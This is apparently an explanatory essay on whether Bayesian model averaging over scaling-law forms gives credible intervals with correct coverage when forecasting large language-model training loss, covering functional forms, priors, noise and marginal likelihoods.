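# Bayesian model averaging for extrapolating AI scaling laws: do its credible intervals achieve their stated coverage?

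## Scaling laws, credible intervals and coverage

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the amount of computation used to train it, its number of adjustable parameters, or the quantity of training data. For language models, the usual measure of performance is loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not see in training, in nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or a piece of one). Loss falls predictably as models, datasets and computation grow, and Weng (2026) counts this among the most important empirical findings in deep learning in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*.

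AI developers fit scaling curves to small training runs and extend them to runs hundreds of times larger. Several curves usually fit the small runs about equally well but predict different results for much larger ones. Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of all these curves and gives an interval for the result. For example, it might give a 90% probability that the large run's loss will fall between 2.31 and 2.53 nats. A developer can plan around that interval only if 90% intervals produced this way contain the actual loss about 90% of the time.

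### The curve and its symbols

The simplest law in wide use relates loss to training compute alone:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. For standard language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The same compute can train a large network on little text or a small one on a lot, with different losses, so the formula needs a rule for the split between parameters and tokens. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives the common rule, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant as models grow.

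E is the irreducible loss, or floor, below which the loss cannot fall under this formula, however much compute is used. The excess loss above the floor is A × C^(−α), where the amplitude A sets its overall size and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−α) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*), and halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With α at 0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the excess, and halving it takes 1,024 times the compute.

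On logarithmic axes, the excess loss follows a straight line only over a middle range. Zhao and Ren place a plateau before this range, where a model has too little data to do better than a best guess, and the floor after it. They also caution that an exponent describes one family of models over the range measured. A new data distribution or training protocol can change both the slope and the floor.

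### Why forecasters extrapolate, and how far

Developers experiment on small models because large ones take far more compute to train. When parameters and data grow together, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a single run with a billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A developer can try hundreds of designs on small models and do the large run once. Forecasters outside the laboratories use the same scaling curves to estimate what a future computing budget would buy.

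A forecast's extrapolation ratio measures how far it reaches beyond its data, and equals the target's compute divided by the largest compute in the fitting range. In August 2026, Marin, an open project that trains language models, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active on any one token, on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs by the six-times rule. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, says in its announcement *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the team published its loss forecast in advance and based it on runs 300 times smaller. If that figure refers to compute, the largest of those runs used around 8 × 10^21 FLOPs.

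Marin has extrapolated this far before with Delphi, a suite of models trained at different scales with one recipe. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of these models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training the largest model, at 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of its final loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a later model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its preregistered loss.

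These forecasts are good, but the figures give only the errors of point predictions. An error of 0.2% would fall inside a wide interval and outside a narrow enough one, so we can't use it to assess coverage without knowing the interval. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argue that a point estimate alone is too risky a basis for deciding whether to spend more on compute, and that forecasters should report a distribution.

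### From a prior to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster knows that the floor E is 2 nats and that the curve passes through 3 nats at 10^20 FLOPs, but does not know the exponent α. Before training any more models, the forecaster thinks α is either 0.10 or 0.15, with equal probability. In Bayesian terms, these starting probabilities are the prior.

The forecaster now trains a model at 10^21 FLOPs and measures a loss of 2.74. The curve predicts a loss of 2.79 there if the exponent is 0.10 and 2.71 if it is 0.15. If individual runs scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the measurement is about three times as probable under 0.15 as under 0.10. The likelihood is the probability of the data under a given parameter value, taken as a function of that value. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to sum to one, which gives 74% for 0.15 and 26% for 0.10.

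The target is a run at 10^23 FLOPs, where the two exponents imply losses of 2.35 and 2.50. The predictive distribution mixes the two forecasts in proportion to their posterior probabilities and adds the scatter of individual runs to each. Cutting 5% of the probability from each end leaves a 90% credible interval of 2.31 to 2.53. In a real fit, the floor and amplitude are also unknown, and every parameter can take a continuous range of values. The predictive distribution is still a weighted average, which Lee and colleagues define over all the curves that the prior allows, weighted by posterior probability.

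### Three kinds of uncertainty

**Noise between runs** is the slight variation in loss when a developer trains the same model with the same recipe but different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights, among other things). *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024), which draws on 485 published models and more than 1,000 fitted laws, reports enough variation across seeds that several small models are sometimes more useful to a forecaster than one large model. This noise would make the next run's loss uncertain even if the forecaster knew the scaling curve exactly.

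**Uncertainty about parameters** concerns the values of E, A and α once the forecaster has chosen the equation. Lourie and colleagues showed this uncertainty by fitting the same law several times to independent samples, each of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data and diverged far beyond it, mainly because estimates of the floor varied greatly from sample to sample. This is expected from the equation, because the floor is hard to distinguish from the large excess loss at small scale but makes up most of the loss at very large scale.

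The same paper shows how this can change a conclusion. It compares two placements for a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals to a steady size, by analyzing the same training runs in two ways. When each design had its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes, but when the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

**Uncertainty about the form** concerns which equation to fit. A researcher's project page, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, fits the three-parameter curve above to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and checks it against runs at 10^21 and 10^22. It also offers a two-parameter power law with no floor, but warns that this version predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the made-up case, a power law without a floor can pass through 3.00 nats at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.79 at 10^21, just as the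 curve with a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.10 does, so those two runs cannot distinguish the two curves. At the target of 10^23, the floorless curve predicts 2.42 and the other predicts 2.50, a gap more than twice the noise between runs.

Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch of observations may mean either that the curve has nearly reached its floor or that it has not yet started to fall.

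Ordinary error bands leave out uncertainty about the curve's functional form. Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band around a curve fitted to synthetic runs. It widens with distance from the data, as it should, but they state that it takes both the floor and the power law as given. More small runs do not necessarily help. They narrow the spread of parameter values within a form, so if the form is wrong, the band narrows around the wrong curve.

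Bayesian model averaging weights each candidate form by its posterior probability, which depends on how probable the observed losses are under that form, averaged over its prior on parameters. Its forecast is the mixture of the forms' predictive distributions with these weights.

### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of repeated cases in which an interval contains the true outcome. It is easily confused with the probability attached to a credible interval, since both may be 90%. A forecaster can compute the credible probability from the prior, the candidate forms and the data from a single set of runs, without learning the outcome. Coverage also depends on what the true outcomes turn out to be.

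A credible interval's coverage can differ from its stated probability when the assumptions are wrong. Suppose the true exponent in the made-up case is 0.08, a value the forecaster never considered. The run at 10^21 FLOPs would then have a loss near 2.83, the posterior would put almost all its weight on 0.10, and the 90% interval at 10^23 FLOPs would be 2.45 to 2.55. Actual losses at that scale would scatter around 2.58. The interval would contain only about one in five of them, even though the forecaster's arithmetic was correct.

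Coverage also depends on which cases one repeats. Coverage in one fixed problem is how often the interval would contain the result if a developer repeatedly trained the small runs and the large run with fresh seeds, keeping the recipe and target the same. Average coverage is how often intervals contain the result across different recipes, datasets and targets. A method can have the right average coverage and still fail badly on some problems. Suppose the curve keeps its shape in five of every six scaling problems, and a method's 90% intervals contain the result in 99% of those. In the remaining sixth, the curve bends beyond the fitting range, and the intervals contain the result only 45% of the time. Average coverage is then exactly 90%.

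Nobody trains a frontier model (one of the largest of its day) hundreds of times to measure coverage for that one problem, so evidence from real training runs has to come mostly from averages over many problems. How useful an average is to a particular developer depends on the mix of problems in it. Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage when problems arise in the proportions that the prior assumes, but the exponent of 0.08 violates that condition.

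Finally, an interval can be for the underlying curve or for the next run's measured loss. The curve gives the average loss that many runs of the same recipe would reach at the target compute, so an interval for a single run must also allow for that run's noise. If the forecaster in the made-up case knew for certain that the exponent was 0.15, the interval for the curve at 10^23 FLOPs would shrink to a point at 2.35, but a 90% interval for the next run would still stretch from 2.31 to 2.40. The band in Zhao and Ren is for the curve. Scoring such a band against single measured losses would count too many misses, even with the right form and a faithful fit. A developer pays for one run and gets one loss, so the interval for the next run matters for the decision.

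The outcome also has to come from the recipe that was forecast. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) records changes to the data mix and two extensions of the context length (how much text the model handles at once) during the run. Open Athena had called its forecast a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. A loss below the forecast could therefore reflect a better recipe, a poor extrapolation or both.

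Measuring coverage fairly requires comparable cases, with similar extrapolation ratios, a training recipe that carries over from the small runs to the large one, and intervals that account for the noise in a single run. Forecasts for three targets from one fitted curve count as fewer than three independent cases because an error in the curve's loss floor would affect all of them. How often does a 90% interval from Bayesian model averaging contain the frontier run's actual loss across comparable extrapolations?

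## Choosing the functional forms to average over

A forecaster has to decide which functional forms to include before computing any weights. A form left out has probability zero, and no amount of data can raise it. If the actual loss follows a curve unlike any in the set, the combined interval can miss it even if the forecaster does everything else well.

### Forms with a single measure of scale

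The simplest candidates predict loss L from one quantity x, which may be compute, parameters or data. Lee and colleagues collect the main ones from earlier work, including the pure power law, the power law with a floor, a shifted form that Bansal and colleagues proposed for machine translation, a form by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that starts flat, and the broken power law that Caballero and colleagues introduced in 2022.

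| Form | Formula | Far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A x^(−α) | Falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A x^(−α) | Levels off at E |
| Shifted (Bansal) | L = A (1/x + d)^α | Levels off at A d^α |
| Flat start (Alabdulmohsin) | L − E = A (L₀ − L)^γ x^(−α) | Levels off at E |
| Broken (Caballero) | L = E + A x^(−α) × ∏ [1 + (x/eᵢ)^(1/sᵢ)]^(−Δᵢsᵢ) | Keeps the exponent of its last segment |

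In the shifted form, d sets how soon the curve flattens. In the flat-start form, L₀ is the loss before the model has learned anything, and γ controls how long the curve stays near L₀. The broken power law joins several power laws smoothly. Break i occurs at scale eᵢ, changes the exponent by Δᵢ, and is sharper when sᵢ is smaller. If these changes make the final exponent negative, the predicted loss keeps rising with scale after the last break.

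Several of these forms include others as special cases. The shifted form becomes a pure power law when d is zero. The flat-start form becomes a power law with a floor when γ is zero, and the broken form does the same when it has no breaks. If the floor is also zero, both become pure power laws.

Two forms that both level off can still give very different forecasts. At large x, the shifted form's excess over its floor shrinks in proportion to 1/x, whatever the value of α, so it flattens much sooner than a power law with an exponent of 0.1. Suppose the measured losses in the made-up case from the previous section are 3.26, 3.00 and 2.79 at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs. A power law with a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.10 passes through all three points, and so does a shifted power law with an exponent of about 0.037. At 10^23 FLOPs, the first predicts a loss of 2.50, while the second predicts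 2.69 and has almost stopped falling. The previous section's floorless power law, which predicts 2.42, misses the added point at 10^19 by 0.04, little more than the noise between runs.

### Forms that separate parameters from data

Developers also vary the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately. The most widely used law for this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it while developing the Chinchilla model:

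L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the loss falls to E + A/N^α, and with unlimited parameters it falls to E + B/D^β. Because the terms simply add, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues couples the two quantities by raising their sum to a power:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

It has no floor, so the predicted loss goes to zero as both quantities grow. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combine the two ideas:

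L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives the additive law, and setting E to 0 and β to 1 gives Kaplan's. When k is between 0 and 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one, because the sum inside the outer power is smaller for a large model and the power is steeper when that sum is small.

A simpler way to couple N and D would be to add a product term, G × N^(−μ) × D^(−ν), to the additive law. Videau and colleagues estimated how the benefit of parameters changes with data and found that G would have to be negative to match their estimate. The law would then predict that a large enough model, trained on little data, gets worse as it grows. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) rejected the product term for the same reason.

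Other researchers reached similar coupled laws from different starting points. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied models that pass over a small dataset many times, and replaced D with the number of unique tokens U. They compared the additive law with two coupled ones:

Quanta: L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

SoftQ: L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

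Quanta is SoftQ with ρ set to 1. Both have the same form as the Skaling law, but with U in place of D and fewer free exponents. Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens and used them to predict five runs with 400 million. The root-mean-square error was 0.031 for the additive law, 0.015 for Quanta and 0.006 for SoftQ.

The Farseer law, from *Predictable Scale* (2025), uses nine fitted parameters to let the effect of data depend more freely on model size. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits both Farseer and the additive law to the same 117 models trained on code, with average errors of 0.82% for Farseer and 1.03% for the additive law. The two laws can nevertheless have very different limits. In this case, the additive fit has a loss floor of 0.22, while the Farseer fit has none.

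Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, started from the limits instead. They point out that the additive law predicts infinite loss as data runs out, when the worst plausible loss is that of a model guessing at random. It also cannot represent overfitting, where a model too large for its dataset does worse on new text. Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ

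T is the number of training examples the model sees, including repeats, and D is the number of unique examples. The loss stays between the floor E and the random-guessing loss L₀. When h is small and data is plentiful, the formula reduces to the additive law. A forecaster planning a run that repeats its data many times needs a form like this in the set.

### The 2026 test of coupled against additive laws

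Videau and colleagues compared scaling laws on the public Farseer grid, which has 404 runs of models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They grouped runs into 14 slices, each with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each slice. They fitted each law once to the lower-compute runs from all slices together and predicted the 112 held-out losses. For comparison, they also fitted a separate power law with a floor to each slice, predicting loss from compute. The table gives average absolute errors as percentages of the loss.

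| Law | Undertrained (1.8–7 tokens per parameter) | Near-optimal (10–40) | Overtrained (56–158) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate power law per slice | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The additive law did worst at near-optimal ratios, where its error was about four times that of Skaling. These are large errors for a loss forecast, since Marin's Delphi forecast came within 0.2% over a much longer extrapolation.

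The separate power laws did best in that same band, which is consistent with the algebra. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, N and D both grow as the square root of compute. If α and β are also equal, the additive and Skaling laws both reduce to E + K × C^(−m), so they are the same curve. The additive law fits poorly when one set of parameters has to cover many ratios. Because the two laws can coincide at a single ratio, runs at only one ratio cannot show whether the coupling is real. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) derives a similar result for product terms, whose coefficient such runs cannot separate from A and B.

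Videau and colleagues then varied the fitting method while keeping the form. Their usual method estimates all the parameters together. The alternative fits differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out the floor, and then estimates the floor separately. They tested both methods on their own grid of smaller models, SK-Grid, by predicting three runs with about ten times the compute of the grid's largest run. The additive law's error was 5.17% with the usual method and 3.67% with the alternative. Skaling's error was 0.70% with the usual method, so changing the form reduced the error much more than changing the method.

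The Farseer data gave the opposite result. For seven runs well beyond that grid, the alternative fitting method cut the additive law's error from 2.46% to 0.79% and Skaling's from 2.32% to 1.55%, so the additive law went from slightly worse than Skaling to clearly better. With only three and seven target runs, neither result settles whether the form or the fitting method matters more in general. But both show that a forecaster who fits one form by one method can be several percent off even when the form fits the existing runs closely. The additive law explained more than 99% of the variation in loss inside both grids.

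Refitting a law to resampled data does not reveal how poorly it extrapolates either. When Videau and colleagues refitted the additive law to five subsets of SK-Grid, its 5.17% error on the far runs had a standard deviation of only 0.28 percentage points. An interval based on that variation would have been far too narrow.

Ajroldi and colleagues found a similar advantage for coupling on separate data. They fitted both laws to models with 48 million to 983 million parameters and predicted the loss of a model with 1.7 billion. The root-mean-square error was 0.0174 for the additive law and 0.0056 for Skaling, with k at about 0.41. The estimated floors were 1.42 and 1.03, respectively. Videau and colleagues caution against giving much weight to such a floor estimate, because k and E can offset each other. A lower k makes the excess loss shrink more slowly, which looks much like a higher floor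 until the runs are very large.

Coupling does not help everywhere. On code models and on Hoffmann's original measurements, Videau and colleagues estimated k at 0.77 to 0.90, close to additive. For the largest models in Hoffmann's data, the additive law's error was 1.16% and Skaling's was 1.28%. Videau and colleagues suggest that k varies partly because researchers tuned the training settings differently. Lourie and colleagues found that such tuning mattered more than any other step in fitting a scaling law, and that forcing α and β to be equal made little difference. I would therefore keep both the additive and the coupled law in the set.

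### How many forms, and with what prior probabilities

Forecasters can choose from many forms. The benchmark in *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers eight scaling problems, with ten different laws for most of them. Adding a form helps when its shape differs from those already in the set. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated curves to produce predictive distributions directly, and they varied which forms generated the curves. On real image-classification curves, the network's typical error on a logarithmic scale was 0.064 with the shifted form alone, 0.050 with the flat-start form alone and 0.038 with both.

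Adding more functional forms soon stops improving forecasts. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found no significant benefit from using more than three types of curve to forecast how a model improves over a single training run. But a form that rarely improves the average forecast can still matter for an interval if it covers outcomes that the other forms miss.

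The forecaster also has to give each form a prior probability. Even equal probabilities depend on how the forecaster counts the forms. In the made-up case, suppose the set contains only the curve with a floor of 2, which predicts 2.50, and the shifted curve, which predicts 2.69, and that further small runs are four times as probable under the curve with the floor. With equal priors, the weights are 80% and 20%, and the 90% interval for the next run is 2.45 to 2.71.

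Now suppose the forecaster adds four slight variants of the curve with the floor. All four make the same forecast as the original and fit equally well. With equal priors on the six forms, the shifted curve's weight drops from 20% to just under 5%. The interval narrows to 2.45 to 2.58 and no longer contains 2.69, even though the data haven't changed.

This can be fixed by dividing the prior probability among families of curves before dividing it within each family. The five variants would then share one half, and the shifted curve would get the other. Curves should be grouped by their forecasts, because similarity between formulas is an unreliable guide to similarity between forecasts. For runs well past the initial plateau, the flat-start form is nearly identical to the power law with a floor. The shifted curve also matches that power law on the three small runs, but its forecast at the target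 differs by 0.19 nats, so it should have its own share.

Unequal priors make sense when forms have different track records. A forecaster could reasonably favor coupled laws for runs that span many token-to-parameter ratios, given the results on the Farseer and OpenEuroLLM data. The evidence for the priors should come from earlier projects, because using the same runs to set the priors and compute the weights would count them twice.

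### One larger form, or a sum of curves

Instead of averaging, a forecaster can fit one form that contains the others. Skaling, for example, contains both the additive law and Kaplan's. This avoids counting duplicates and allows intermediate values of k. If the true k is 0.41, an average of the additive law and a law with k fixed at 0.2 includes no law with the right curve, but a fit of Skaling can find it.

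The drawback of a larger form is that it has more parameters to estimate from the same data. A continuous prior on k also gives zero probability to k = 1. If the additive law is correct, an average that includes it can give it most of the weight and produce a narrower interval than the larger form, which still allows for nearby values of k. A forecaster can get some of both benefits by averaging over Skaling and its special cases, provided the priors are chosen for them as one family.

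More flexibility does not guarantee better forecasts. Farseer has three more parameters than Skaling, but in Videau and colleagues' tests its error on longer training runs was 4.13%, against 0.88% for Skaling and 1.98% for the additive law. They could not find a substantially better fit for Farseer with other fitting methods, including Farseer's own. Li and colleagues point out that a single form can also have several distinct, nearly equally good fits that give different predictions at the target, so a Bayesian calculation that explores only one of them will give too narrow an interval.

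Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, take the larger-form approach much further. Their formula extends the broken power law to any number of inputs, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate, and adds terms for overfitting and badly chosen training settings. They compared it with three simplified versions that can approximate the same range of curves if given enough breaks. The full formula still extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

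With enough breaks, any of these four formulas can match any continuous positive curve over the fitting range as closely as one likes. The data then cannot determine the curve outside that range, so the forecast depends on which continuations are easy to express with the formula and, in a Bayesian fit, on the priors on its parameters.

A third approach adds several curves together and fits the sum. Adriaensen and colleagues, following earlier work by Domhan and colleagues, model performance at training step t as

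y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + w₃f₃(t) + noise

They estimate the three coefficients, the nine curve parameters and the noise level together from a single likelihood. A coefficient w of 0.5 means that half of that curve goes into the prediction, whereas a model weight of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance that the curve's form is the right one.

Bayesian model averaging and a weighted sum of the candidate curves give different intervals. With equal weights on forecasts of 2.50 and 2.69, Bayesian model averaging gives a distribution with two peaks and only about a 2% chance of a loss between 2.56 and 2.63. A weighted sum of the two curves can produce any value between the two forecasts. This is an advantage when the truth is a blend that no single candidate describes, since model averaging then tends to settle on one wrong form as data accumulate.

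Sums of power laws can also extrapolate poorly, because the component that shrinks most slowly makes up a growing share of the excess loss. Suppose one component has an exponent of 0.05 and makes up 10% of the excess loss at the edge of the fitting range, while the rest has an exponent of 0.30. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the slow component makes up 38% of the excess. A small error in estimating it from the small runs therefore becomes a large error in the forecast.

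The prior on the coefficients also needs care. Adriaensen and colleagues found that Domhan's original flat prior put almost all its probability on impossible curves, such as ones with accuracies above 100%. They restricted each coefficient to between 0 and 1 and discarded any curve that left the possible range or ended lower than it started.

Averaging over a few distinct families, including a flexible form such as Skaling, is useful for a long extrapolation because a forecaster can see which assumption produces each part of the interval. A sum is more useful for shorter forecasts, where blending matters more than the eventual limit.

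### Changes of slope beyond the fitting range

None of these approaches can detect a break in slope that leaves no trace in the small runs. Caballero and colleagues examined this with a network learning sparse parity, a task in which the loss barely moves for hundreds of steps before falling. They simulated noiseless curves from their fitted law, as if they had averaged unlimited runs. Even then, they could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it. A smooth break starts to bend the curve before its center, so it can be detected from nearby points, but a sharp or distant break cannot.

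A forecaster can still include curves with later breaks in the set. In the made-up case, the curve with a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.50 at 10^23 FLOPs. With a sharp break at 10^22, that loss becomes 2.56 if the exponent halves and 2.40 if it doubles. All three curves are identical up to 10^21, so they give the same probability to every small run, and their relative weights stay the same as in the prior.

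If the forecaster gives each kind of break a 10% prior probability, the 90% interval widens from 2.45–2.55 to 2.40–2.57. All the extra width comes from the forecaster's judgment about how often breaks occur. The forecaster could base that judgment on records of past scaling runs, but not on the new small runs.

Lee and colleagues chose to leave such breaks out. The simulated curves used to train their network can have breaks, but a curve that is falling at the end of the observed data never changes slope later. They argue that almost anything could happen after an unseen break, so allowing for one would produce excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. Leaving these breaks out keeps the intervals narrow enough to be useful, but it makes their coverage conditional on the present trend continuing. Loss is almost always still falling at the end of the small runs used in a frontier forecast,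 so this condition applies to nearly every interval a developer would want.

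## Computing the weights and the combined interval

A form's weight depends on how probable the measured losses are under that form, so the calculation starts with an assumption about how far a run's loss can differ from the form's curve.

### The likelihood and the noise scale

Let Lᵢ be the measured loss of run i, xᵢ its scale, and f(x; θ) the curve with parameters θ. The usual assumption is that errors in log loss are normal:

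log Lᵢ = log f(xᵢ; θ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

An error of 0.01 in log loss is about 1% of the loss, so this treats noise as a fixed percentage at every scale. For n independent runs, the log likelihood is

−n log σ − ½ Σ [(log Lᵢ − log f(xᵢ; θ)) / σ]² + constant

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this likelihood to predict from small runs whether a change to a recommendation model will help at full scale. Its main law is a power law without a floor, so log loss is linear in the coefficients and least squares gives the posterior directly. The forecast follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution because the noise scale is uncertain. Five runs and three coefficients leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise,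 so a 95% interval extends 4.3 scale units either side of its center, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

When the curve has a floor, the model is no longer linear, and Chen and colleagues use the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard algorithm that draws parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. They compute a forecast from each draw. Adding a random error with standard deviation σ to each forecast turns forecasts for the curve into forecasts for a single run.

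Their results show how unstable such probabilities can be with very few runs. They tested replacing one component of Wukong, a model that predicts clicks, with an attention module. After four small runs, the method gave a 92.2% probability that the change would lower the full-scale loss by at least 0.05%. After a fifth run, the probability was 0.0%, and the change raised the loss by 0.1%. For a learning-rate change, the probability rose from 0.1% to 99.3%, and the change did help. Four runs leave one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, so a close fit that occurs by chance can look like precise measurement. Fitting a curve of the wrong shape could also produce these swings.

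Normal errors also give a single bad run a lot of influence. A run six standard deviations from the curve lowers the log likelihood by 18, enough to decide a comparison between forms by itself. Under Student-t errors with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, the same run lowers it by 5.8. Heavier tails are sensible when some runs may be badly tuned, but the forecaster should choose them before seeing which form benefits.

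The noise scale σ can be estimated from repeated seeds or from residuals, the gaps between the measured losses and the fitted curve. Repeats measure the noise directly, but a few repeats at one scale give an imprecise estimate. With five repeats, the 95% range for σ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Five repeats at each of ten scales narrow this range to 0.82 to 1.28 times the estimate, if the noise is the same at every scale.

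A forecaster who fits the average loss of five repeats should use σ/√5 in the likelihood and σ when forecasting a single large run. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) trains every model five times but averages the predictions before computing the loss. Its curves therefore describe a five-model ensemble, which usually has a lower loss than one model.

Estimating σ from residuals needs no extra training runs, but residuals mix noise with misfit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a systematic pattern in them may point to a regime change, an effect of the data mixture or an optimization artifact that the law leaves out. A forecaster who treats that pattern as noise will overestimate σ and make a poor form look more acceptable. It is better to give every form the same prior on σ, based on runs repeated with different seeds where they exist, and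 to average over σ along with the other parameters.

### Counting runs rather than checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. One run can supply dozens of checkpoints, each with its own loss. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends fitting to them, because laws fitted only to the end of training predicted significantly worse. Practice varies. Hoffmann and colleagues used the last 15% of each run, and only 29 of the 51 scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reported which checkpoints they used.

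Including several checkpoints from each training run can improve the point forecast but make the model weights unreliable. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, a data order and any tuning mistakes, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors of m checkpoints have correlation ρ, their average carries as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent measurements. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent measurements. Fifty such runs provide 500 data points but are equivalent to only about 61 independent measurements, so a likelihood that treats all 500 as independent overstates the evidence about eightfold on the log scale.

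One remedy is to split the error into a part that all of a run's checkpoints share and a part specific to each checkpoint, and to estimate the size of both. A simpler one is to compute the weights from only each run's final loss. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) also treats each run as a unit, but to estimate parameter uncertainty. It builds 1,500 synthetic datasets by sampling whole runs with replacement and refits the law to each.

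### The marginal likelihood

The likelihood describes one curve with particular parameter values. To compare whole forms, the forecaster averages it over each form's prior:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Here y stands for all the measured losses and M for the form. The weight of form k is then

w_k = P(M_k) p(y | M_k) / Σ_j P(M_j) p(y | M_j)

where P(M_k) is the form's prior probability.

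*A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2017) works through a small example whose integral has an exact answer. Someone answers ten true-or-false questions, and their unknown success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every score from 0 to 10 then has a marginal likelihood of 1/11, or about 0.091.

A rival model that fixes the success rate at one half gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.246 and a score of 2 a probability of 0.044. A score of 5 therefore favors the fixed model by a factor of 2.7, while a score of 2 favors the flexible model by a factor of 2.1. With its best success rate for a given score, the flexible model fits that score at least as well as the fixed model does. But it spreads its probability over all eleven scores, so each score gets less than it would at that best rate.

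The same penalty applies to flexible scaling laws. For a parameter with a uniform prior and a roughly normal posterior, averaging over the prior multiplies the best-fit likelihood by about √(2π) times the posterior standard deviation, divided by the width of the prior. If the posterior standard deviation is 1% of that width, the averaged likelihood is about 40 times smaller than the best-fit likelihood. The width of the prior therefore affects the model's weight even when it hardly affects the fitted curve, as the next section shows.

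The penalty applies only to parameters that the data constrain. Connell, Billig and Phillips (2022), in *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?*, averaged polynomials of different degrees, each fitted to ten noisy points. Once a polynomial had enough terms, the data barely constrained any further coefficient, so its posterior matched its prior. The marginal likelihood then leveled off instead of falling. They stopped at degree 6 to keep near-duplicate models from dominating the average. The penalty likewise does not apply to a break beyond the fitting range of a scaling law.

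Even the units of x can change the weights. Lee and colleagues used sampling to fit several forms separately, and chose a prior range for each. They first divided x by its largest value, so the amplitude A became the excess loss at the largest run. With x in raw FLOPs, A would be the excess loss of a run that used a single FLOP. For one form that failed at small x, they scaled the largest value to 1,000 instead. Using the same numerical prior range at a different scale changes what the form predicts and therefore its marginal likelihood.

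### Methods for computing the integral

The obvious way to estimate a model's marginal likelihood is to draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods. In the quiz example, Gronau and colleagues get 0.0945 from twelve draws, close to the exact value of 0.0909. This method works badly when the posterior is much narrower than the prior. If the data confine each of three independent parameters to 1% of its range, only one draw in a million falls in that region.

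The awkward shape of scaling-law posteriors adds another difficulty. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to 138 runs of a chemistry model. The 95% interval was about 4,600 to 390,000 for the amplitude on model size, but only 0.77 to 1.09 for its exponent. A larger amplitude can offset a steeper exponent over the fitted range, so the good fits lie along a long, curved ridge.

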